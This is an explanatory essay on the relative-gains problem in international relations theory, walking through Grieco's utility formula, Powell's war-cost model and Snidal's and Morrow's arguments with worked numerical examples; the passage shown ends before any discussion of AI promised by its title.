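# Relative gains and cooperation between rivals when gains compound, from trade theory to AI

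## The dispute over what states want from cooperation, 1979 to 1990

In international relations, the relative-gains problem is the difficulty two states have in agreeing on a deal that would benefit both, but one more than the other. The state that would gain less may refuse because its partner could later use the difference against it. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens and why. Neorealists, whose founding text is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), counted the problem among the main limits on cooperation. Neoliberal institutionalists accepted much of the neorealist picture of the world, but they thought that states had more to fear from partners who break their promises than from unequal gains, and that international institutions could reduce this danger.

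Both schools started from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements or protect them from attack. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them.

Suppose a trade agreement would leave state A 10 units better off than no agreement, and state B 20 units better off. These are their absolute gains. A state's relative gain is its own gain minus its partner's, so A's is minus 10 and B's is plus 10. If they care only about absolute gains, both should sign. Also suppose that each state starts with a capability of 100, and that each unit of gain adds a unit of capability. After the deal, A has 110 and B has 120. A is stronger than before, but its share of their combined capability has fallen from 50 percent to just under 48. The two schools disagreed about how much that fall should matter to A.

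### Cheating as the main obstacle

The neoliberals took their model from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a common view that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

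The agreement between A and B becomes a prisoner's dilemma once each side can cheat, for example by paying hidden subsidies to its exporters. Suppose A gets 15 and B loses 5 if only A cheats, while B gets 25 and A loses 5 if only B cheats. If both cheat, the agreement is worthless and both get 0. A then does better by cheating whether B complies (15 against 10) or cheats (0 against minus 5), and the same is true for B. Two states that play once and care only about their own payoffs will both cheat and forgo a deal worth 30 between them.

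Repeating the agreement can make compliance the better choice. Suppose it runs year after year with no fixed end, and B complies until A first cheats and never again after that. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to A today. Compliance brings A 10 + 10w + 10w² + …, which equals 10/(1 − w). Cheating brings 15 once and nothing afterwards. A does better by complying whenever w is above 1/3, and the same calculation for B gives 1/5. So two selfish states with only moderate patience can sustain an agreement that nobody enforces, provided each notices when the other cheats.

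Robert Axelrod built *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) on this result. He ran computer tournaments in which strategies for the repeated game played one another, and the winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, published the same year, applied the reasoning to trade, money and oil. Keohane accepted the realists' premises that states are self-interested and have no government above them, but set out to show that the realists' pessimistic conclusion did not follow. He argued that institutions, then called "regimes", could help states cooperate. Regimes are the rules, norms and procedures around which governments' expectations settle in some area of policy. A regime has the same states deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats puts more future cooperation at risk. It also makes cheating easier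 to spot. Keohane granted that members give up some freedom to change course later in return for these benefits.

In "Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy" (1985), Axelrod and Keohane called cheating and deception endemic in world politics. That may overstate the danger. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, cites an observation by Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the previous generation, that states have scrupulously observed international law in most instances over four centuries. Lieshout attributes this to states guarding their credibility because they will need partners again. This is close to the neoliberals' own mechanism, so the correction does little to weaken their argument. If anything, it suggests that states can often overcome the problem the neoliberals set out to solve.

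More important, each player in the standard game cares only about its own payoff, so B's 20 doesn't enter A's calculation. Arthur Stein, another member of the school, openly called this a liberal assumption about self-interest. Keohane made an exception for what he called positional goods, such as status, where one side can rise only if another falls, and Charles Lipson made one for security relationships. Outside those areas, the neoliberals treated the partner's gain as irrelevant. The retrospective *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) is right that such a simple model gives liberals no way to dismiss the realist worry. The realists' complaint was that states compare their gains, and the repeated game shows only that cooperation can be worthwhile in the long run for players who don't.

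### Who will gain more

Waltz had raised that complaint five years before Axelrod's and Keohane's books appeared. He wrote that insecure states that could cooperate for mutual gain have to ask "Who will gain more?" rather than whether both will gain. In his example, a gain is split two to one, as in the deal between A and B, and the state with the larger share might use the surplus on a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. In a passage quoted in an Open University course text, he added that even the prospect of large absolute gains for both sides will not get states to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its new strength.

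This obstacle to cooperation doesn't require bad intentions. Waltz attributed it to insecurity, and above all to each side's uncertainty about what the other will want in the future. B may be entirely friendly today, but A can't know who will govern B in twenty years, when B will still have the extra capability.

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) developed Waltz's paragraph into a full reply to the neoliberals. His main charge was that they used only half the meaning of anarchy. According to *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, Knowt's unsigned study notes on his work, neoliberals take anarchy to mean that no one enforces rules, while realists take it to mean also that no one protects states. The lack of an enforcer makes a state worry that its partner will cheat, and the lack of a protector makes it worry about the partner's strength, however the partner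 gained it.

If inspectors could catch every hidden subsidy, neither side could cheat. For Axelrod and Keohane, this would remove the main obstacle to cooperation. But Grieco's state A would still get 10 from the deal while its partner got 20. Grieco concluded that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large.

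Oran Young had read realists as claiming that states want the highest possible rank, and Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's book, had suggested that a state might value a lead over others for its own sake. Grieco accepted that some states have these motives, but he claimed only that all states are "defensive positionalists", which fear that another state will move ahead and do not necessarily want to move ahead themselves. The difference between fearing falling behind and wanting to lead becomes a problem when he later expresses the motive as a formula.

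As evidence, Grieco pointed to cases in which partners had quarreled over shares. According to studies he cites, plans for a European Economic and Monetary Union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden and West Germany was taking too much of the gain. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, and dropped its opposition once it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden. These cases fit his argument, but they are also consistent with states caring only about their own gains. A government that complains of disproportionate burdens may be getting too little from the deal to make it worthwhile, whatever its partner gets. To tell the two explanations apart, one needs a case in which the absolute gain is clearly large and the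 state still holds back.

Grieco argued that evidence of relative-gains concerns in economic relations among the advanced Western countries would strongly support realism, because most of these countries were allies and neoliberals should have been closest to right about them. He added that neoliberals who wanted an equally hard test should study military dealings between East and West. His own test, a 1990 book on the trade codes agreed in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, belongs with the later empirical tests.

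### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed his argument as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much a state likes it:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. When k is 0, the second term vanishes and the state is the egoist that neoliberals describe, concerned only with V. As k rises, each unit of the partner's lead reduces the state's utility more. Grieco compared k with a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly one country feels that it must match another's weapons.

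For state A, V is 10 and W is 20, so U = 10 − 10k. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 5 to A, half its value to an egoist, and A still accepts. At k = 1 A is indifferent, and above 1 it refuses. In general, a state that expects to gain less than its partner refuses once k exceeds V/(W − V), its own gain divided by the gap. For a given k, the decision therefore depends on the state's own gain as well as the gap. A deal worth 100 to A and 110 to B has the same gap of 10, but A would refuse it only if k were above 10.

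The formula also changes the prisoner's dilemma. The table applies it to A's four possible outcomes in the trade agreement.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | A's utility, k = 0.5 | A's utility, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10 | 20 | 5 | −10 |
| A cheats, B complies | 15 | −5 | 25 | 55 |
| A complies, B cheats | −5 | 25 | −20 | −65 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 0.5 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation is harder to sustain. Cheating is worth 25 to A, because it sets B back as well as enriching A, while steady compliance is worth only 5 a year. A will comply only if 5/(1 − w) exceeds 25, so w must be above 4/5, compared with 1/3 for an egoist. A moderate concern with gaps therefore worsens the cheating problem that neoliberals emphasize, and a stronger concern creates a new problem.

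At k = 2, A now prefers the outcome in which both cheat (0) to the one in which both comply (−10). Game theorists call a game with this ranking Deadlock, and Grieco called his version "Amended Deadlock". Patience and inspection are useless here because they protect mutual compliance, which A does not want.

B is ahead, so a higher k makes the deal more attractive to B, whose utility from mutual compliance is 20 + 10k. If both governments use the same numbers, only the one that expects to fall behind will refuse, though one refusal is enough to prevent the deal. For both to reject cooperation, each has to believe that the other will gain more. That can happen where gains are hard to measure, as with technical standards or access to government contracts. The Knowt notes list the "politics of metrics", meaning how states come to agree on a measure of their gains, among the subjects that Grieco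 wanted scholars to study.

### What sets k, and what a partner can do about it

The formula's usefulness depends on how well one can explain what changes its coefficient, k. According to the same study notes, Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies who face a common enemy. He expected it to be higher for a state in relative decline, and higher again where the partner can easily turn its gains into military power. This last condition is an example of conversion, in which a state turns a larger share of today's gains into a military, bargaining or economic advantage later. A state might therefore react very differently to a wheat deal and a jet engine deal that split the benefits in the same proportions.

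In the 1988 article, k is always above zero, even between allies. But in the 1990 book, k is positive in virtually all of a state's cooperative relationships. The exception is allies facing a clear and immediate threat.

Grieco's remedy for an uneven deal was the side payment, compensation that one partner gives the other to make the deal acceptable. The formula shows how large the payment must be. If B gives A an amount t from its 20, A has 10 + t, B has 20 − t, and the gap shrinks to 10 − 2t. With k at 2, A's utility is 10 + t − 2(10 − 2t), or 5t − 10, which is positive when t exceeds 2. B can therefore secure the agreement by paying a little over 2, and it keeps almost 18. If A worries more about the gap, B must pay more, but however large k becomes, a payment of 5 is enough because it leaves each side with 15.

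On Grieco's own formula, an uneven split never has to prevent a deal that benefits both partners if they can measure, divide and transfer the gains, because B would always rather pay A than go without the deal. His pessimism must therefore rest on cases where B cannot pay, or where A doubts that the payment will make up for how powerful B becomes.

European governments had used the device, and Grieco cites three cases. Italy and Ireland received subsidies to join the European Monetary System, the successor to the failed monetary union. During talks from 1968 to 1970 on Nordek, a proposed Nordic economic arrangement, Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely have supported Norwegian industry. West Germany ran "offset" programs that reduced the foreign-exchange cost of the American commitment to Europe, in response to American complaints about who was paying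 for NATO. None of these cases shows whether the recipient was worried about its absolute or its relative gains, because a subsidy raises the recipient's absolute gain by as much as it lowers the donor's.

According to the study notes, Grieco also advised that agreements include safeguards and exits, so that a state can join knowing it may renegotiate if the gap grows dangerous. Keohane, by contrast, saw commitment as much of the point of a regime. A clause that lets A leave when it falls behind reassures A, but it also shortens the future interaction on which cooperation in a repeated game depends.

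### Objections to the formula

The most detailed criticism came from Lieshout, who accepted every basic premise of realism and tried to show that Grieco's conclusions did not follow. One of his objections is that Grieco's equation doesn't match his written claim. Grieco writes that a state refuses whenever its partners would gain more, but his equation subtracts the gap, multiplied by a weight k, from the state's own gain. Lieshout takes a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. According to the written claim, the first state refuses because it would gain 35 less. According to the equation with k = 0.7, it signs, because 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive. The discrepancy is larger when the gap is narrow. If the gains are 25 and 26, the written claim still implies refusal, but under the equation the state refuses only if k exceeds 25.

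Lieshout concluded that the formula makes cooperation easier, the opposite of what Grieco intended, but this is true only in comparison with the sentence. Compared with the neoliberals' egoist, a state with a positive k always finds an uneven deal harder to accept when it trails. The sensible repair is to keep the formula and drop the sentence, which in effect requires an infinite k. Grieco had already moved in that direction in the 1990 book, where a state refuses if gaps in gains will "substantially favor partners". Lieshout finds this wording more ambiguous than the original, but it better matches the formula, in which a gap stops a deal only if it is large enough relative to V.

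Before he turns to the equation, Lieshout also objects that states judge a deal against what would happen without it. Grieco's statement of when states refuse leaves this comparison out. Lieshout says a state facing destruction by a powerful enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it, though it may loathe the fact. Conversely, a state will reject an arrangement that favors it over its partner if it prefers things as they are. The equation can account for the first case as long as V measures the difference between having the deal and not having it. V is then enormous because the state's survival depends on the deal, and only an equally enormous gap in gains could outweigh it.

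The second case reveals a more serious fault. The formula's single k rewards a gap in the state's favor at the same rate as it punishes a gap against it. Suppose that under some arrangement A would lose 5 and B would lose 10. With k = 2, A's utility is −5 + 2 × 5 = 5, so A should welcome the arrangement because it hurts B more. A state that wants a lead would behave this way. Gowa had described such states, but Grieco had said they were not typical. A defensive positionalist would need a formula in which the second term counts only when W is larger than V. In the deals at the center of the dispute, both sides gain and one trails, and the two formulas give the trailing state the same utility. The fault therefore does not affect Grieco's main claim, although his equation describes a more aggressive state than his prose does.

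The longest-running objection is that k is assumed. In *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, Halás calls it an unfortunate gap that the original debate never formalized this sensitivity coefficient. Unless k is fixed beforehand, the formula is compatible with anything A does, because an observer can say that k was high if A refuses a deal and low if A signs. Grieco's list of conditions is a partial answer, because it implies that declining states will refuse more often than rising ones. But it gives no rule for combining the conditions, so there is no way to tell whether a declining ally under threat should have a k of 0.2 or 5.

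Lieshout tried to improve on Grieco's equation. In his version, a state gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to its own gain and the remaining weight, 1 − λ, to the difference between its gain and its partner's. For a single deal with payoffs known for certain, this is Grieco's equation on another scale, with k equal to (1 − λ)/λ, and Lieshout's own example of 25 against 60 gives the same result as before. The new part is his explanation of what determines the weight. Lieshout argued that states care most about gaps when they are close to each other, geographically or politically, and nearly equal in power, because then even a small addition to one side's capability looks like a threat to the other. A very strong state has little to fear from a weak neighbor's progress, and the weak one is reluctant to provoke a quarrel. He also expected the concern to fade inside a successful arrangement,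 as the members specialize and come to depend on what it gives them. These claims can be tested, unlike k by itself, but Lieshout derived them from assumptions and did not test them.

Earlier writers had traced the quarrel between the schools to different assumptions about what states want. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell instead assumed that states care only about their own gains, and asked when the threat of force would make a rival's gain dangerous to them. Grieco replied in a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

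## Powell's model of 1991: why a rival's gain matters

The two states in Powell's 1991 model care only about their own gains. Depending on their situation, one may still turn down a profitable deal because the other would gain more.

Economists treat firms in much the same way. A firm in a crowded market sells at the going price, while a monopolist restricts output to raise the price. Both want to maximize profit, but they behave differently because their markets differ. The political scientist Steven Miller uses this comparison in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* to explain what was wrong with the dispute between neorealists and neoliberals. Each school explained the behavior it expected from states by assuming a preference that would produce it. Powell held states' preferences fixed and varied their constraints, above all the cost of using force.

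### Trade first, then a choice about war

In the model, two states first decide how far to open their markets to each other. A state that buys enough to affect world prices can gain from a moderate tariff, because importing less pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. It gains at its partner's expense as long as the partner stays open, but if both impose tariffs, both can end up worse off than under free trade. Each state is therefore tempted to cheat, much as A and B were in their trade agreement. Powell cites a 1953 article by Harry Johnson that analyzed such tariffs and the retaliation they provoke.

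The two states' trade policies together determine how much each state gains, and the gains add to military strength. If one state gains more than the other, its odds of winning a war between them improve. A formula that gives each side's chance of winning a conflict from the two sides' capabilities is called a contest function. In a common version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the combined capability, so a state with 60 of 100 units wins 60 percent of the time.

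Each state then decides whether to attack. Fighting brings losses whoever wins, but the winner can take what the two would otherwise have shared. Each state compares what it expects from a war, after subtracting those losses, with what it expects from continued peace. Both can foresee this comparison when they set their trade policies, so a state weighing a deal has to consider what its partner will do with the proceeds afterwards.

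### The cost of fighting as a switch

The numbers in this example are not Powell's. Suppose A and B expect to share a future stake worth 100, and each gets 50 if they stay at peace. A war gives the winner everything and lowers each side's payoff by c. Neither state discounts the future. They start out equally strong, so without any new deal each would win a war half the time and could expect 50 − c from it. That is less than 50, so they stay at peace.

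A joint project would now give A 5 and B 10 immediately, and raise B's chance of winning a war from 0.50 to 0.55. Suppose fighting takes only 3 from each side (c = 3). After the project, B can expect 55 − 3 = 52 from an attack and only 50 from peace, so it attacks. A can expect 45 − 3 = 42 from that war, plus the 5 from the project. That total of 47 is 3 less than A would have without the project, so A refuses to take part.

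If c = 10, B can expect only 45 from an attack, so it leaves A alone. A ends with 55 and so accepts the same project, with the same split and the same effect on B's strength. The table shows the outcome for these and other costs.

| Cost of war to each side | B's payoff from attacking (peace gives 50) | Does B attack? | A's total with the project (50 without it) | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
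| 1 | 54 | Yes | 49 | Refuses |
| 3 | 52 | Yes | 47 | Refuses |
| 4 | 51 | Yes | 46 | Refuses |
| 6 | 49 | No | 55 | Accepts |
| 10 | 45 | No | 55 | Accepts |

When c is below 5, B still attacks, so a higher cost of war makes the project worse for A. When c is above 5, B's extra strength makes no difference to A.

A cares about B's larger gain only because it would reduce A's future 50 by 8, though at c = 3 an observer could easily think A cared about B's gain for its own sake. A would refuse this project, which gives it 5, but accept one that gave each side 2, because equal gains would leave the odds even and B would have no reason to attack.

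The threshold is 5 because B's chance of winning a stake of 100 rises by 0.05, which is worth 5 to B. In general, B attacks when the stake multiplied by the rise in its chance of winning exceeds the cost of fighting. Whether a cost is high enough to deter B therefore depends on the other two quantities. With a stake of 300, B would attack even at c = 10, because the same rise would be worth 15.

The rise in B's chances depends in turn on how large the gains are relative to the states' existing capabilities. If each side's chance equals its share of combined capability, and both start at 17.5, the project raises B's chance to 0.55, since B then has 27.5 out of 50. If both start at 100, B has 110 out of 215, or about 0.51, and would not attack at c = 3. Two large powers can therefore ignore a gap that would alarm two small ones, even if c is the same for both pairs.

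### What becomes of the two schools

When the cost of fighting is high, A considers only its own gain of 5, as the neoliberals assumed. When the cost is low, A refuses a profitable deal because of what B could do with a larger gain, as Waltz and Grieco expected. Powell therefore presented many of the differences between the schools as special cases of his model. Anarchy can't explain why A acts differently, because there is no authority above A and B in either case. The neorealists were right that the lack of a protector can make a rival's gain dangerous, but they also needed a premise about how attractive war would be.

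When war does little damage, the neoliberals' remedy for cheating, which is the threat to end cooperation, can also fail. Suppose A and B agree on a different project that gives each of them 5, but B can cheat and take 10 while A gets nothing. A would respond by cutting off trade, which would reduce each side's future payoff from 50 to 40. If war is impossible, B complies, because 5 + 50 is more than 10 + 40. Now suppose that cheating would also raise B's chance of winning a war to 0.60. At c = 3, B can cheat, attack and expect 10 + 60 − 3 = 67, which is more than the 55 it gets by complying. B would be fighting for the whole stake, so the threat of losing A's trade deters it only if c is above 15. Miller makes the general point in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that once one player can destroy its opponent, the two are playing a different game. A may therefore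 be reluctant to accept even an equal split, since B could gain an advantage by breaking the agreement. In that case, the neoliberals' fear of cheating and the neorealists' fear of a stronger partner are the same fear.

Patience can also make cooperation harder here, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it made states readier to comply. In the illustration with c = 3, A gains 5 now and loses 8 later if it signs. If A values a future payoff of 1 at w today, it refuses whenever w is above 5/8, so it signs only if it is fairly shortsighted.

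Waltz emphasized uncertainty about what a partner will want later, which the illustration can include. Suppose A doesn't know whether B will find an attack worthwhile and puts the probability at q. Compared with having no project, A gains 5 if B stays peaceful and loses 3 if B attacks, so it accepts as long as q is below 5/8. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop this deal. But if war were destructive enough that A would lose 30 instead of 3, A would refuse once q rose above 1/7. Waltz's argument is therefore most convincing for states that a war would ruin, if they can't rule out a partner that would suffer little from attacking.

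The model fits some of Grieco's evidence badly, such as Norway's resistance to trade cooperation with Sweden. Nobody seriously expected Sweden to invade Norway, so the cost of fighting was effectively prohibitive. On Powell's account, Norway should then have ignored how much Sweden gained. Either Norway was complaining that its own gain was too small, or governments worry about a partner's gain for reasons unrelated to war. Grieco took the second view, objecting that Powell had left out other sources of this concern.

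### An effect mistaken for a cause

Powell returned to the subject in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), a review of two collections of writings from the dispute. According to Miller's summary in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Powell argued that scholars had confused effects with causes. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including the offense-defense balance (how easy it is to attack compared with defending). An analyst may still assume that states care about relative gains, but then has to explain why they care more in some cases than in others.

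This changes how to interpret Grieco's coefficient k. In a note, Powell allowed that Grieco's formula might be a "reduced form", an equation that summarizes the result of a process without describing the process. Someone who saw A refuse the project at c = 3 and accept it at c = 10 would infer that k had fallen from above 1 to below 1, although A wants the same things in both cases. Powell objected to Grieco's apparent claim that every model needs a separate term for relative gains, since his own model omits the term and still produces a state that refuses.

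The difference matters when circumstances change. If new defensive weapons made war much more expensive, an analyst who treated k as part of A's character would expect A to keep refusing, while one who had traced the refusal to the risk of attack would expect A to sign.

Powell also thought the prisoner's dilemma might have contributed to the confusion. In a single round of that game, a player's best move is the same whatever the other player does, so its preferences are enough to predict its action. In most strategic situations they aren't enough, because the best move depends on what others are likely to do. Powell added that an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. For example, an outcome of 5 from the project is better for A than nothing when the project is considered alone, but in the larger game, accepting the project is a move that may lead to war.

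### The objection that the question is badly posed

Wagner, in *War and the State* (2007), went further and treated the whole debate about realism as unproductive. In his first chapter, he attacks arguments whose premises don't imply their conclusions. Miller's review of the book, also titled *War and the State* (2025), lists the debate over absolute and relative gains among Wagner's examples of "approaches" that pass for theories. A theory has implications that evidence could contradict, while an approach is a way of looking at things, which Wagner said no one could test empirically. Powell recommended the book as required reading, so he apparently didn't see its argument as a threat to his own work.

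Miller supports Wagner's verdict with an argument from bargaining. When two states divide something of fixed size, such as a territory, whatever one gets the other loses. All gains are then relative, so it makes little sense to ask whether states "pursue" relative gains. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their contested border. It reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962, so India accepted less than it claimed. In Miller's view, any goodwill that followed was a benefit of the agreement and doesn't turn India's relative loss into an absolute gain.

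Miller is right about the stake of 100, which A and B can only split or fight over. But the project creates another 15, and both can be better off with it than without it, as they are when c = 10. Likewise, India lost only if the agreement is compared with everything India wanted. If absolute gains mean what a state gets from a deal compared with having no deal, both countries may have gained from a quieter border. Miller has therefore shown that many agreements involve dividing something of fixed size, but not that the distinction between absolute and relative gains is empty.

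His complaint about explanation holds up better. Realists attribute failed cooperation to anarchy, which is always present and so can't explain why some deals fail and others succeed. Miller thinks liberals often bring in institutions just as conveniently. Powell's model largely escapes this criticism because the cost of fighting varies between pairs of states and over time. It implies that, other things being equal, two states should tolerate more unequal deals as the cost of war between them rises. One could test this, though the cost of a war that hasn't happened is hard to measure.

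Wagner instead began from bargaining and asked how the threat of violence affects what each side will accept. *War and the State* is an admiring review, but it repeats a complaint by James Fearon, another theorist of bargaining and war, that Wagner's book is often clearer about what it rejects than about what it proposes.

### Missing bargains and missing states

Bargaining is also the most important thing missing from the illustration and from Powell's 1991 model. Once the project has produced its gains, B has a 55 percent chance of winning a war but still gets only half the stake in peace. B can accept that half or fight, but it can't ask for a larger share and A can't offer one, even though a peaceful adjustment would spare both the damage of war. If they could bargain, they might avoid the war that A fears.

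Bargaining could also make B's gain matter in cases where the model treats it as harmless. At c = 10, B does not attack, so A keeps its 50. In practice, a stronger B might demand concessions, relying on A's wish to avoid war. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, although a nuclear war would have done each side more harm than any victory could make up for. A model in which strength matters only when somebody attacks can't easily explain that policy. The policy would make more sense if the allies feared how a stronger Soviet Union might behave in a crisis, or what it could do in wars too small to go nuclear.

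The states in the illustration can't respond by arming either. If they could, A might accept the project and spend part of its 5 on defense. If spending 2 reduced B's chance of winning to 0.53, B would gain nothing from an attack even at c = 3, and A would end with 53. But B could also spend some of its 10 on weapons. Powell addressed the choice between arms and consumption in a later article, "Guns, Butter, and Anarchy" (1993).

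Powell notes in his 1994 review that with only two states, A has no one to ally with, so it can balance against B only by arming. A third state might come to A's aid and make an attack on A unprofitable. A can't count on this, since threatened states sometimes fail to combine. Powell mentions an example other scholars had used, the expansion of the Roman Empire. A third state could also take A's place in the project. A would then lose 5 by refusing, and B would still get its 10.

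## Arguments that the concern rarely blocks a deal, 1991 to 1997

Between 1991 and 1997, three political scientists argued, for different reasons, that concern about relative gains rarely blocks a deal. Duncan Snidal examined how the problem changes with more than two states. James Morrow considered a state's ability to arm in response to a rival's gain, and Peter Liberman asked whether restricting trade with a rival makes a state safer.

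### More than two states

Neorealists describe international politics as a competition in which doing better than others matters more than doing well. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examined what follows if they are right. He agreed that concern with relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. If each cares only about the difference between their gains, each will oppose any change the other favors. The Open University's *China and the USA*, a course text, gives the example of China and the United States caring only about the ratio of their capabilities. Faster Chinese growth then counts as an American loss, and the two will agree only to changes that leave the ratio unchanged.

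Third states change this calculation. In a simplified numerical version of Snidal's argument, a state's utility is its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. Suppose a deal gives A 10 and B 12. With only two states, A's utility is 10 − 12 = −2, so it refuses. With five, the three outsiders gain nothing, so the other four states gain 3 on average and A's utility is 10 − 3 = 7. A accepts because, although it falls 2 behind B, it moves 10 ahead of each outsider.

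| Number of states | A's utility if A gets 10 and B gets 12 | A's utility if A gets 10 and B gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −10 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 11 | 8.8 | 8 |

With n states, A gains from the deal as long as B's share is less than n − 1 times A's. If there are eleven states, A would refuse only if B got more than ten times as much as A.

A state can also lose by staying out. If A refuses and B makes the same deal with C, C gets the 10 instead, the four states other than A gain 5.5 on average, and A's utility is −5.5. Refusing lowers A's utility by 12.5, whereas a state that cared only about its own gain would lose 10. A state that worries about its standing may therefore be more eager to join than one that doesn't.

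Snidal thought relative gains could still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate. Suppose A must choose between the deal with B and one with C that gives each partner 9. A makes a deal either way, but its choice of partner depends on the number of states. In a world of three, A's utility is 4 with B and 4.5 with C, so it chooses C, giving up some of its own gain to avoid strengthening B. In a world of five, its utility is 7 with B and 6.75 with C, so it chooses B.

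These results depend on outsiders gaining nothing. If all five states join an agreement that gives A 10 and each of the others 12, A's utility is −2, as it was in the two-state world. The same happens if outsiders share in the benefits without joining. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, similarly claims that Snidal's model covers only two cooperating states and that his conclusions fail for public goods (benefits that nobody can withhold from others) among many states. The summary bases this claim on its author's MA dissertation and doesn't give the proof, but the simple formula gives a similar result.

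In the formula, A also worries equally about every other state. Suppose instead that A gives B's gain a weight s and divides the remaining weight among states that gain nothing. A deal that gives A 10 and B 20 is then worth 10 − 20s to A, which refuses it if s exceeds 1/2. In a world of two hundred states, A might still put nearly all the weight on one hostile neighbor and behave as if the world contained only two. A's decision therefore depends on its number of serious rivals, which may be far smaller than the number of states.

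### Grieco's reply and the problem of percentages

In a 1993 exchange with colleagues, Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal answered with another proof, meant to show that concern about relative gains fades as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to. Powell's reply discussed method, particularly the value of starting from different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. He and Snidal both presented their work as part of a theory that drew on each school and took context into account.

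Grieco's worry could still apply even if Snidal is right about the effect of numbers. Having more states involved reduces concern about relative gains when a state's fears are spread among them, but not when it fears only one of them. Realists have often had that second kind of rivalry in mind.

A decade later, Mosher's *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System* (2003) challenged two other assumptions. Mosher argued that states compare percentage gains, not amounts, and that new states now come from the breakup of old ones. Suppose A and B each have a capability of 100, and B breaks up into four states of 25. A then makes a deal with one of them, in which A gains 5 and the new state gains 6. Measured in amounts, A's utility is its own gain minus the average gain of the other four states, or 5 − 6/4 = 3.5. In percentages, A grows by 5 percent and its partner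 by 24 percent. The average for the other four states is 6 percent, so A falls one point behind, even though there are now five states instead of two.

Mosher concluded that the concern can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. He used this to make predictions about breakups, such as the Soviet Union's, and mergers, such as the European Union. Percentages show how quickly a partner is catching up, but they can make a small state look more dangerous than it is. After the deal, A has 105 and its partner, which grew by 24 percent, has 31. A partner of A's size that grew by the same percentage would be much more alarming.

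### When cheating doesn't pay to begin with

Snidal also found that, between two states, comparing gains does much less harm to cooperation if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. He still thought relative gains gave theorists an important justification for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, because states that compare gains have an extra reason to cheat.

Suppose two neighbors can each pay to vaccinate their cattle. If both do, the disease disappears and each gains 5. If only one does, it loses 5 because infections keep coming across the border, while the other saves its money and gains 3. If neither does, both get 0. Neither side has a reason to cheat on a partner that complies, because it would gain 3 instead of 5.

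Under Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), with k at 0.5, cheating on a partner that complies is worth 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. That is more than the 5 from mutual compliance, so the comparison of gains has created a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma is mild, because if the game repeats on the same terms as the trade agreement, each side complies as long as w, the weight it gives to next year's payoffs, is above 2/7. If cheating had brought 10 instead of 3, the game would have been a prisoner's dilemma from the start. Egoists would then have needed a w above 1/2 to cooperate, and states with k at 0.5 would have needed one above 5/7.

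A weak concern may do no harm. In the original vaccination game, nobody wants to cheat on a complying partner until k passes 1/4, while in the version where cheating brings 10, any positive k makes cooperation harder. The difference shrinks as the concern grows, and at k = 2 the original game requires a w of about 0.74 and the other version about 0.88. This illustration also has equal gains, so it covers cheating but not Waltz's question of who will gain more.

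### Spending the gain on arms

The states in Powell's 1991 model couldn't arm in response to a rival's gain. Morrow (1997) argued in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* that the case for refusing trade leaves out this option. A state that sees a rival growing stronger can build up its own forces, and trade gives it money to do so. To isolate the effect of how the gains are split, Morrow considered trade that both sides could enforce, so neither had to worry about cheating.

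In the earlier example, the agreement gives A 10 and B 20. If B spends 4 of its 20 on arms, A can restore the military balance by spending 4 as well, which leaves A 6 better off than before the agreement. Matching B would use up A's whole gain only if B spent 10 or more on arms, at least half of its own gain. In general, A is better off with trade as long as the share of its gain that B spends on arms is smaller than A's gain divided by B's.

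States rarely spend close to half of their extra income on arms. If B spends 5 percent, it adds 1 to its arms spending and A keeps 9. At that rate, A would do better by refusing only if B's gain were more than 20 times A's. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching page, likewise says that states prefer no trade only when the terms are extremely disadvantageous.

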